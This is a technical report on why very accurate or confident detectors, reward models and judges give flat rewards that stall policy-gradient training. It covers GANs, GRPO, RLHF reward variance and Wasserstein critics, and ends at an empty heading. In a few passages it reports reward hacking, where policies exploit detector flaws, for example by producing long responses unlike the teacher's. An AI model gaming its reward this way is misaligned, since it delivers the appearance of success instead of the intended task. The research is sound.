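# When a Detector Becomes Too Strong to Train Against: Flat Rewards from Discriminators, Reward Models and Judges

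## Detectors, critics and judges as sources of reward

Many machine-learning systems learn from scores given by a second model. For example, a language model writes an answer, the second model scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method when no simple rule can check the output, such as whether a story is good or whether a software patch reads as though a programmer wrote it. A model trained on examples can score both. But if the scoring model gives every attempt nearly the same score, training has almost no information about which attempts to favor, and this can happen because the scoring model is very accurate.

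This report uses "detector" for any model whose evaluation of an output becomes a reward, including models called discriminators, reward models, monitors and judges. The model being trained is called the policy, as in reinforcement learning. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y, and running the policy draws one output from that distribution.

Most detectors first compute a logit, a raw score z that can be any real number. The sigmoid function then converts it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the formula z = log(D/(1−D)) recovers the logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 to about 0.88, and a logit of 5 to about 0.993. Doubling the logit from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007 to the probability. Some detectors skip the sigmoid. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the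 standard reward model for chatbots outputs a raw score, while models that predict whether an answer is correct output a probability.

### Gradient access and score access

The idea of training one network against another's verdict became famous with generative adversarial networks, or GANs. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, describes the set-up. A generator turns random noise into an image. A discriminator receives an image, either from a dataset or from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. The discriminator trains as an ordinary classifier while the generator trains to push that probability up. If both networks have enough capacity, the game has an equilibrium at which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half for everything. (So a flat score can also mean that the job is done.)

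In an image GAN, the generator has gradient access, which means it receives both a score and the direction and size of the change to each pixel that would raise that score. Both networks are differentiable, so the chain rule can be applied from the discriminator's output back through the pixels to the generator's weights. One image is enough to compute an update.

A discriminator's gradient cannot pass back through sampled text, because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed list, and no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". Goodfellow notes that a GAN with standard backpropagation cannot have discrete variables at the generator's output. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) met the same obstacle in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, when they trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. Their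 discriminator compared the two models' responses, but the sampling step between the small model's weights and its finished response has no derivative, so they used the discriminator's score as a plain reward. This is score access, in which the policy produces a complete output and gets back a number.

Robots usually have only score access too, but for a different reason. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the GAN idea to control problems, where a policy has to learn a task from recordings of an expert and has no reward signal. A discriminator learns to tell the policy's states and actions from the expert's, and its output serves as the reward. The policy's states also depend on the environment, which the learner cannot differentiate. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) got around this by adding a forward model, a differentiable predictor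 of what the environment does next, so that the discriminator's derivatives could reach the policy. A policy's kind of access is therefore partly an engineering choice. According to the same paper, learning without the forward model requires many more interactions with the environment.

The meaning of "flat" depends on whether training uses the detector's gradient or only its score. With gradient access, learning stalls when the detector's output has no slope at the generated image. With only score access, the slope is irrelevant, and learning stalls when the sampled outputs all get the same score.

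### One prompt, four answers

Policy gradient methods are the standard way to learn from bare scores. The policy samples an output y, the detector returns a reward R(y), and the update shifts the policy's weights in the direction that makes y more probable, in proportion to the reward. Averaged over many samples, the update is

E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ],

which is exactly the gradient of the expected reward. R appears only as a multiplier. Nobody has to differentiate it, so it can come from a neural network, a unit test or a person pressing a button.

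If a detector gives every output the same reward, the policy's expected update is zero, whether that reward is 0.01 or 0.99. This is because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one, so raising some must lower others, and the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own samples is zero. For the same reason, adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged.

Practitioners subtract a constant from the reward because this makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. The constant, called the baseline, is roughly the reward that an average answer to the prompt would get, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Lambert notes that an advantage of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

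Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the usual choice for language models, trains an additional network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

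advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a policy writes four answers to one question and the detector gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the advantages are +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update makes the best answer much more likely, the second-best slightly more likely, and the other two less likely. Real groups are larger. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question.

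If the detector instead gives all four answers 0.98, every deviation from the mean is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports the same effect with a reward based only on whether the final answer is right. When every sampled answer to a problem was correct, the group produced no gradient, and the number of such problems kept growing as the model improved.

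GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so scores of 0.0009, 0.0006, 0.0004 and 0.0001 give exactly the same advantages as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. This preserves the signal if the tiny differences carry information, but amplifies noise if they don't. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Lambert describes, leaves out the division, so the smaller scores would move the policy a thousand times less than the larger ones.

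### Reward models, text detectors and debate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned raw language models into chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model trains on their choices, typically with a Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. A policy gradient method then trains the language model, called the policy, to increase the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*). The reward model usually stays frozen while the policy changes.

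A text detector learns to tell human writing from machine writing, and developers can reward a policy for producing text that the detector classifies as human. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the detector's probability by a correctness check, so a bug fix earns a reward only if it passes the tests, and the reward grows the more the fix looks like a human's patch. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses a language model that grades by a written rubric, and tunes the instructions for writing rubrics to widen the gap in scores between expert human texts and model texts.

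*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue over a question in short turns while a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Each model trains to maximize its own probability of winning. In a formal version from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater receives the probability that the verifier accepts, and the opponent receives one minus that probability. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates, which makes the judge a detector like any other.

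The word "critic" has three meanings across these literatures. In parts of the GAN literature, it means the detector, the network that scores the generator's samples. In reinforcement learning, it means PPO's additional network, which supplies the baseline by predicting how much reward the policy is about to get. This network doesn't judge the answers. If every answer earns 0.98, it learns to predict 0.98 and the advantages shrink to zero, just as they do in GRPO. In work on debate, a critic is a player that attacks another model's answer in front of a judge. "Value network" is a safer name for the baseline predictor, which leaves "critic" for the player in a debate. "Teacher" is also ambiguous, though less so. Razin and colleagues use it for the reward model, while Chi and colleagues use it for the model that the student imitates.

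### Four meanings of "strong"

A "strong" detector may be one that ranks outputs correctly, gives scores close to 0 or 1, gives calibrated probabilities, or is hard to pass. A detector can have some of these properties without the others. The invented numbers below start from the four answers above and change one thing at a time.

| Detector | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
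| Original | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| All logits multiplied by 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| All logits lowered by 7 | 0.0081 | 0.0014 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Original, pass mark 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, pass mark 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of output pairs that the detector puts in the right order. The top three rows have the same ranking accuracy because the order is the same in each. Ranking accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs the evaluator counts. A text detector that scores every human text above every machine text is perfect on mixed pairs, but it may still order two machine texts wrongly. A policy gradient compares only machine texts, because every output in the group came from the policy. Razin and colleagues similarly warn that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's outputs differ from what the policy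 writes.

Confidence, meaning how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, flattens the reward when all the outputs fall on the same side. In the row with lowered logits, the detector rejects every answer, and the gap between the best and worst shrinks from 0.8 to 0.008, although their logits are as far apart as before. In the row with multiplied logits, the detector is also extremely confident, but answers A and D are further apart than before, so confidence alone does not flatten the reward.

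A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so about nine in ten of the outputs it scores at 0.9 are genuine. Good calibration does not prevent flat rewards. If the policy's outputs are easy to tell from genuine ones, a calibrated detector should score all of them near 0. Correcting a detector's overconfidence restores differences between the outputs' scores only where the confidence was unjustified.

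A threshold turns the score into pass or fail. *DAPO* uses a pass-or-fail reward, with +1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and −1 for anything else. The threshold sets how strict the reward is, and whoever designs the reward can move it without changing the detector. At a threshold of 0.5, two of the four answers pass. At 0.95 all four fail, so the reward no longer distinguishes A from D.

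### Exploitable or uninformative

The usual worry about detectors is that they are too weak, which allows reward hacking, where a policy raises its measured reward by exploiting the detector's errors instead of doing the task better. Chi and colleagues saw this when they froze their discriminator and kept training the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator working on raw text may rely on any statistical difference, such as verbosity or formatting, and push the policy towards superficial imitation. A judge can also rank responses wrongly. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that off-the-shelf judges underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose, so using their scores as reward encourages worse writing.

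A developer who builds a better detector to prevent reward hacking can end up with a flat reward, where the model's outputs all score nearly the same. Goodfellow observed that in the original form of the GAN game, the generator's gradient vanishes once the discriminator rejects its samples with high confidence. Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it scores the policy's likely outputs almost equally. A developer can tell a flat reward from reward hacking during training because the score hardly moves, whereas under reward hacking it climbs while the outputs get worse.

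The definitions allow a detector to rank outputs well and still keep its scores apart, but ordinary classifier training makes that hard. Most discriminators minimize cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the logits of correctly classified examples grow in magnitude, even when no examples are misclassified. Where real and generated outputs are easy to tell apart, more training therefore keeps making the discriminator more confident long after its accuracy has stopped improving.

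## How a confident classifier's score becomes a flat reward

### What the ideal discriminator computes

A discriminator that trains to tell reference outputs from generated ones has an ideal solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Write p(x) for the probability (or density) of an output x under the reference distribution, and q(x) for its probability under the generator or policy. The discriminator sees equal numbers of both kinds. Cross-entropy training pushes it to maximize log D(x) on reference outputs and log(1 − D(x)) on generated ones, so the part of its objective that concerns x is

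p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

The derivative with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)). Setting it to zero gives

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The matching logit is log p(x) − log q(x), the logarithm of the density ratio. If human writers are about 7.4 times as likely as the policy to produce a text, its ideal logit is 2. The discriminator therefore measures where an output probably came from, not how good it is. An excellent paragraph gets a low score if the policy writes it far more often than people do.

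Substituting D* back into the objective gives 2·JSD(p, q) − 2 log 2, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2.

Here KL(a‖b), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(a/b) over samples from a. The JSD is zero when the two distributions are identical and never exceeds log 2, about 0.693. In the original GAN game, the generator is trained to lower the discriminator's objective, so against an ideal discriminator it minimizes the JSD.

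Now suppose that the supports do not overlap, so no output can come from both distributions. At every reference output, q is zero, so m equals p/2 and log(p/m) equals log 2. The same holds at the generated outputs, with p and q swapped. The JSD is therefore exactly log 2, however far apart the distributions are. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example in which the reference is a vertical line segment and the generator's output is a parallel segment at horizontal distance θ. The JSD is log 2 both at θ = 5 and at θ = 0.001. It drops to zero only when the segments coincide, so moving the generated segment closer does not lower the JSD until then.

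In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) argued that image generators are typically in this position. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into the 12,288 numbers of a 64 × 64 color image can reach only a thin sheet of at most 100 dimensions inside the space of all images. Real images seem to lie on thin sheets too. Two such sheets almost never coincide over a whole stretch, so their overlap has probability zero and a perfect discriminator exists. This is true however close the sheets are, even when the generated images look excellent. Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that a perfect discriminator can be constant around almost every real and generated image, which leaves the generator no slope to follow.

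Text is different in theory, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. Its support therefore includes all human text, and the divergence never quite reaches its maximum. This matters little in practice, because the score can flatten long before the overlap disappears.

### Two bell curves six units apart

Let the reference distribution be N(0,1), a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation 1, and let the generator produce N(6,1). Both densities are positive everywhere, so formally the supports overlap completely. The ideal logit is

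z(x) = −x²/2 + (x − 6)²/2 = 18 − 6x.

A typical generated sample is at x = 6, where the logit is −18 and D is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The generator should move this sample left, toward 0. In the original game it does so by lowering log(1 − D), whose slope is −D times the slope of the logit, or about 9 × 10⁻⁸. The slope of log D is (1 − D) times the slope of the logit, or about −6. Lowering log(1 − D) and raising log D both move the sample left, but log D is about 66 million times as steep.

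The discriminator's logit falls by 6 for every unit step to the right, at x = 6 just as at x = 3. The information is still in the logit, but squashing the logit into a probability hides it.

The average over all generated samples is about 0.012, which is less extreme than the figure for x = 6 because a few samples land near x = 3, where the ideal discriminator's output is close to 0.5 and log(1 − D) still has a slope. But only about one sample in 740 falls below 3, and a batch of 64 has roughly a one-in-twelve chance of containing such a sample. Most updates are therefore much smaller than the average, and a few are much larger.

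### The frozen-generator experiment

Arjovsky and Bottou measured the effect in real networks. They trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional image GAN, and took the generator after 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training images). Then they froze each generator, trained a discriminator from scratch against it, and recorded the size of the gradient that the generator would have received under the original loss. That gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100 per cent in under 50 steps. Its error went to zero even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images were already good.

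A theorem in the same paper predicts the decline. If the discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, in both value and slope, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. Training the discriminator thoroughly therefore gives an accurate estimate of a gradient that is nearly zero, while stopping early leaves a larger gradient from a less accurate discriminator. The experiment is a stress test, because ordinary GAN training updates the generator every few steps and so never trains the discriminator for 4,000 steps against a fixed generator.

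Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, attribute weak gradients to the divergence being minimized rather than to a discriminator that is too good. They proved that for f-divergences, a broad family that includes the JSD and the KL divergence in both directions, the gradient through an ideal discriminator equals the gradient of the divergence itself. A better discriminator therefore always gives a better estimate of that gradient, even when the gradient is weak.

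The JSD between the two bell curves is already within one per cent of its ceiling, so moving the generator slightly can barely change it. The reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), has no ceiling, and its gradient can be obtained from the same ideal discriminator. For these curves, the reverse KL equals 18 and initially changes by 6 for each unit the generator moves.

### Changing the generator's loss

The usual fix is the non-saturating GAN loss, which keeps the discriminator but trains the generator to increase log D, because log D stays steep where D is near zero. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, with an ideal discriminator, each step reduces KL(q‖p) − 2·JSD(p, q). The minus sign worried them because it seems to push the distributions apart. Shannon and colleagues showed that the expression equals 2·KL(m‖p), where m is the average of p and q. They named this the softened reverse KL. It is a proper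 divergence with its minimum at q = p, so the minus sign is harmless.

Changing the loss also changes what the generator learns when it cannot match the reference exactly. Shannon and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of two, and the original and non-saturating losses gave different curves. The softened reverse KL heavily penalizes outputs that the reference would rarely produce but puts little penalty on gaps in coverage, which is consistent with the sharp but repetitive images that GANs often make.

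The steeper gradient from log D can also be noisy. It equals ∇D/D, and near a perfect discriminator both ∇D and D are close to zero, so small errors in either could greatly change the ratio. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the errors in D and ∇D are independent random noise, each component of the gradient follows a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails give it infinite variance. When they repeated the frozen-generator test with log D, the gradients grew larger and more erratic as the discriminator trained, and updates based on them made the images markedly worse. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, likewise concludes that the log D loss relieves vanishing gradients but contributes to unstable, oscillating training.

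The Cauchy result probably overstates the problem, and Arjovsky and Bottou call its independence assumption too strong. If a network computes D as the sigmoid of a logit z, then ∇D/D = (1 − D)∇z, so the tiny denominator cancels. The network may estimate the logit's slope, ∇z, badly, but that slope does not become huge merely because D is small. The growing gradients also fit this account, since a discriminator that keeps training on separable data keeps making its logit steeper.

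A generator can still learn well from a strong discriminator. A well-known example is StyleGAN, a high-quality image generator trained with the non-saturating loss plus a penalty on steep gradients. Shannon and colleagues plotted its discriminator's outputs and found that the discriminator easily distinguished real images from generated ones most of the time.

### A critic with a slope limit

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou changed the detector instead. Their Wasserstein GAN replaces the classifier with a critic, a network f that can output any real number but whose slope may not exceed a fixed limit. Training maximizes the critic's average score on reference outputs minus its average score on generated outputs. With a slope limit of 1, the largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the minimum average distance that probability mass must move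 to turn one distribution into the other.

For the two parallel segments this distance is θ, so it shrinks steadily as they approach each other. For the bell curves it is 6, and the best critic is f(x) = −x, with a slope of −1 everywhere. The slope limit prevents the critic from widening the gap by making its scores more extreme. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommend training the critic to its optimum, where its gradient is most reliable. In their demonstration with two Gaussians, the ordinary discriminator saturated, while the critic's scores formed a nearly straight line.

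In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues gave the critic five updates for each generator update and limited its slope by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. A wide clipping range slows the critic's progress toward its optimum, and a narrow one can make gradients vanish again in a deep network. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) objected that developers can rarely train a critic to convergence, and that a converged critic would overfit the training images anyway. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) found that these critics do not approximate the distance between the two distributions, and that approximating the distance between small batches more closely makes the samples worse. The slope limit seems to contribute more to the method's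 success than the distance does.

A critic's score is also a poor measure of realism. The critic f(x) = −x scores x = −10 higher than x = 0, although the reference distribution almost never produces −10. The ideal logit, 18 − 6x, has the same defect. Both functions still show which way to move from the generator's current position. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) shows more generally that an optimal critic can have its highest values away from the real data, though its gradients remain useful. If the detector stops training, a policy that keeps maximizing the score can overshoot the reference, which may partly explain what happened when Chi and colleagues froze their discriminator.

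### Four drafts and a bare score

Even when a policy is trained only on a detector's scores, the detector's slope matters indirectly, because a detector that is flat wherever the policy samples gives every sample the same score. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in robot imitation, where a perfect discriminator gives low predictions for everything the policy does, so the rewards become zero or constant. They add that a policy gradient does not use the reward's gradient but still needs a smooth reward for sensible updates. They replace the discriminator with a reward that scores each movement by its closeness to a blurred version of the expert's data. This method performed about as well as an adversarial one on several measures.

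Suppose a policy writes four drafts and a text detector gives them logits of −10, −9, −8 and −6. The detector rates all four as almost certainly machine-written, but its odds that the fourth is human-written are about 55 times its odds for the first. The table shows how much of that difference remains under four kinds of reward.

| Reward | Scores of the four drafts | Minus the group mean | Then divided by the standard deviation |
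|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no signal |
| Probability to two decimals | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no signal |
| Raw probability | 0.00005, 0.00012, 0.00034, 0.00247 | −0.0007, −0.0006, −0.0004, +0.0017 | −0.70, −0.62, −0.41, +1.72 |
| Logit | −10, −9, −8, −6 | −1.75, −0.75, +0.25, +2.25 | −1.18, −0.51, +0.17, +1.52 |

The threshold and the rounding destroy the ordering, and no later step can recover it. Rounding is a real risk when the judge is a language model that writes its confidence as a number. Floating-point arithmetic also rounds, but unevenly. A 32-bit float can represent 10⁻³⁰ but not 1 − 10⁻³⁰, so very confident rejections can still be ranked, while very confident acceptances all become exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17. Using the logit directly avoids both problems.

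The raw probability keeps the drafts in the same order, but before standardization the best draft's advantage is only 0.0017, compared with 2.25 for the logit. How much this matters depends on the rest of the update. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, rescales gradients by their recent size, so a reward that is small for every prompt can still produce steps of normal size. But a batch mixes many prompts, and a prompt with advantages around 0.001 has almost no effect on the update when another has advantages around 0.4. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy can also come to dominate the update, because it doesn't shrink with the reward.

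### What standardization restores

Dividing by the group's standard deviation in GRPO restores the size of the probability rewards but not their spacing. The third draft's advantage is +0.17 under the logit and −0.41 under the probability, so training on the logit makes that draft more likely, while training on the probability makes it less likely. The fourth draft's advantage of +1.72 is almost the maximum possible in a group of four, which is √3, or about 1.73. When the logits are far below zero, the probability grows exponentially with the logit, and the policy mostly learns to copy the best draft. When they are above zero, the policy mostly learns to avoid the worst draft instead. For example, logits of 6, 8, 9 and 10 give standardized probabilities of −1.72, +0.41, +0.62 and +0.70.

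Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which limits how much the rescaling can enlarge small differences. A constant of 0.0001 shrinks the four drafts' advantages by about a tenth. If all four logits were 7 lower, the best draft's advantage would fall from 1.72 to about 0.016.

Now suppose that four drafts are equally humanlike, but the detector gives them logits of −8.1, −8.0, −8.0 and −7.9 because of irrelevant details of wording. After standardization the top draft gets +1.41 and the bottom one −1.41, almost as much as if the differences were real. If the developer subtracted the mean without dividing, the largest advantage would be only 0.1, compared with 2.25 for the best draft in the earlier group. Using logits without the division therefore keeps advantages large for genuine differences and small for accidental ones. With raw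 probabilities, skipping the division makes the advantages tiny in both cases.

How informative the scores are depends on how large their spread is compared with the detector's error, measured on the same scale. We can't determine this from the size of the probability gap. The four original logits, for example, have a standard deviation of about 1.5. That spread is informative if retraining the detector from a different random start would shift each logit by 0.1, but mostly noise if it would shift each one by 2.

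Logits this far from zero may be unreliable. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a generated text's logit is D, which is 0.0025 for the fourth draft and 0.00005 for the first, so training has almost stopped adjusting the detector on such texts. A logit of −10 also means that the detector rates the policy as about 22,000 times as likely as a human to write the text. Even if every machine text in the training set resembled that text, the set would need about 22,000 human texts to include one like it. The logit in the bell-curve example was exact because it came from known densities. A trained classifier's ordering of the drafts it rejects may reflect real differences, but its training does almost nothing to correct that ordering if it is wrong.

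### Choosing the reward function

A developer with access to the logit can turn it into a reward in several ways. The functions in the next table all rank outputs in the same order, but differ in where they spread the rewards apart. The slope column shows how much the reward changes per unit of logit. The last column gives the divergence that a policy step reduces if the discriminator is ideal and stays fixed during the step.

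| Reward | Range | Slope against the logit | Divergence reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 to 1 | D(1 − D) | KL(p‖m) |
| log D | −∞ to 0 | 1 − D | 2·KL(m‖p), the softened reverse KL |
| −log(1 − D) | 0 to ∞ | D | 2·JSD(p, q) |
| Logit | −∞ to ∞ | 1 | KL(q‖p), the reverse KL |

When the detector rejects everything, D is near zero. The slopes of D and −log(1 − D) are then also near zero, while the slopes of log D and the logit stay near 1. For the four drafts, log D therefore gives nearly the same advantages as the logit, and −log(1 − D) gives nearly the same advantages as D. When the detector accepts everything, D and log D go flat, so only the logit keeps its slope in both cases.

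The divergences follow the same pattern. KL(p‖m) and the JSD have upper bounds, so they barely change while the policy is far from the reference, whereas the reverse KL and its softened version have no upper bound.

Damani and colleagues give a slightly different list. They match D with the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, −log(1 − D) with one half of the JSD, the logit with the reverse KL, and the square root of D/(1 − D) with the squared Hellinger distance. Their list describes the value of the average reward when the discriminator is ideal. Shannon and colleagues had pointed out, in discussing earlier GAN work, that matching a divergence's value is different from matching its gradient while the discriminator stays fixed. With a fixed discriminator, the reward D corresponds to minimizing KL(p‖m), because the derivative of KL(p‖m) with respect to q(x) is −p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is −D*(x). The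 practical difference is small, since KL(p‖m) and the Vincze–Le Cam divergence are both bounded and both reach zero only when the policy matches the reference.

Damani and colleagues chose D itself as the reward in their method, VARL. VARL multiplies the reward by the correctness check, so it needs a reward that is never negative. With the logit, a draft that passed its tests would earn −6 and one that failed would earn 0, so the policy would learn to fail. Log D has the same fault. They also wanted a bounded reward, because rare, enormous rewards make policy-gradient updates erratic. Of the four functions they compared, only D is both positive and bounded.

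D is also flat because it is bounded, and VARL leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all four drafts had passed their tests, they would have earned between 0.00005 and 0.0025, compared with 0 for a failed draft. The policy would have lost the signal about style and nearly all of the signal about correctness. The method therefore depends on a discriminator that is not too confident, and Damani and colleagues update theirs only when its accuracy on the newest outputs is below 80 per cent.

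Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, offer a further argument for a reward that is linear in the probability. They studied agents that learn alongside a discriminator, for example an agent that moves a small viewing window over a cluttered picture so that a classifier can recognize the digit in it. Here the agent and the discriminator cooperate, and the reward depends on the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label. If the ideal probability is P and the discriminator's estimate is off by δ, a linear reward is off by δ. A logarithmic reward is off by about

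δ/P − δ²/(2P²).

Suppose the errors in P average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.005. When P is 0.5, the logarithmic reward has a standard error of about 0.01 and almost no bias. When P is 0.01, the standard error is about 0.5, and the reward is too low by about 0.12 on average.

In the experiments, a linear reward with negative values clipped to zero beat the logarithmic reward on digit recognition, robotic object counting and a task in which an agent must invent distinguishable skills. The gain was largest on the skills task, where the discriminator chooses among 128 labels and P is often close to zero. The pass-or-fail reward also did worse than the linear one, which Li and colleagues attribute to the loss of information about how uncertain the discriminator is. When they replaced the learning discriminator with a fixed, fully trained one on the digit task, all three rewards performed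 about equally well, which is good evidence that the linear reward's advantage came from handling noise.

The result does not directly apply to a policy that a mature detector confidently rejects. In a cooperative task, the probabilities rise as both networks learn, so logarithms amplify noise only temporarily. In adversarial training, D can stay near zero, where a linear reward has almost no spread. The argument also assumes that the error δ does not shrink along with P. If the network's errors arise in the logit, an error of 0.5 there changes log D by at most 0.5, however small D is.

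Logarithms have a drawback when a group contains both good and bad drafts. Suppose four drafts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.001. Under D, the standardized advantages are +1.30, +0.38, −0.23 and −1.45. Under log D, they are +0.72, +0.57, +0.43 and −1.72, so the update mostly discourages the one bad draft and hardly distinguishes the other three. A developer whose scores mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.9 has little reason to replace D. When all the scores fall below 0.01, log D and the logit are the only rewards in the table with any spread left, but they help only to the extent that the detector can rank outputs it has already rejected.

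## Reward variance and learned reward models in RLHF

Reward models for chatbots usually output a raw score that no sigmoid flattens, but their rewards can still be flat. Bradley–Terry training widens the score gap between the two answers in each training pair, but does not directly widen the gap between two answers that the policy would write. A reward model can therefore rank a benchmark's pairs well and still give nearly equal scores to everything the policy produces. Razin and colleagues analyzed how this affects learning.

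### Accuracy and reward variance

Their analysis assumes a ground-truth reward, an ideal score that lies behind people's preferences and that nobody can observe directly. The reward model r stands in for it. Accuracy here means ranking accuracy, measured against the ground truth. The reward variance of r on a prompt is

Var(r) = E[ (r(x, y) − r̄)² ], with y drawn from the policy and r̄ the policy's average reward on prompt x.

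Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs sampled independently from the policy, so it is large when the reward model gives very different rewards to the outputs that the policy is likely to write.

Accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks outputs correctly, while variance measures how widely its rewards are spread, so a reward model can have high variance and low accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1. A reward model that assigns each output +1 or −1 at random has about the highest variance possible, but training on it teaches the policy nothing useful. A reward model that ranks every output correctly with scores between 0.500 and 0.501 has perfect accuracy, but its variance is at most 0.00000025.

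### A lower bound on learning time

The central theorem covers policy gradient training in very small steps, for any language model that writes token by token. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by a chosen amount is at least

C · V^(−1/3),

where C depends on the chosen amount, the drift penalty, the maximum output length and how strongly the model's logits respond to its weights. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the ground-truth reward as well as to the reward used in training, and accuracy does not appear in it.

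The first step of the proof is easiest to see for a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable logit for every possible output. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit of output y is π(y) · (r(y) − r̄). The squares of these terms sum to at most the reward variance, because π(y)² is never larger than π(y), so the norm of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward. In a real network the outputs share weights and the available bound is looser, so the exponent is −1/3 instead of the −1/2 for tabular policies.

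In the second step, Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow fast once training begins. Without this step, a small gradient at the start would not prove that learning will be slow.

The theorem guarantees slow learning when reward variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee fast learning when variance is high. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training multimodal reasoning models, proves that for the simplest policy gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is in the reward used for training, so even the random scores above could produce it.

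### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

We can easily construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning slow by ranking all outputs correctly but keeping their rewards between 0 and 1/T. The reward variance is then at most 1/T², so the learning time of a tabular policy grows at least in proportion to T, which can be as large as we like.

For the comparison, Razin and colleagues pick one good output, give it a reward of 1, and give all the others small rewards in the wrong order. This reward model ranks at most 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible outputs. The policy still reaches the target in a time inversely proportional to the good output's starting probability. For a chatbot, that time can still be long, because the probability of any particular long answer is minute.

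A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels, and at each level some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Accurate reward models are also usually harder to hack.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, but one reward model rewards only A and another rewards only B. A policy that often writes A and almost never writes B gets varied rewards from the first model and nearly constant ones from the second, so it learns more from the first. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes B and almost never writes A, so no single leaderboard of reward models can be right for every policy.

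None of this applies to best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score. The result depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### The Pythia experiment

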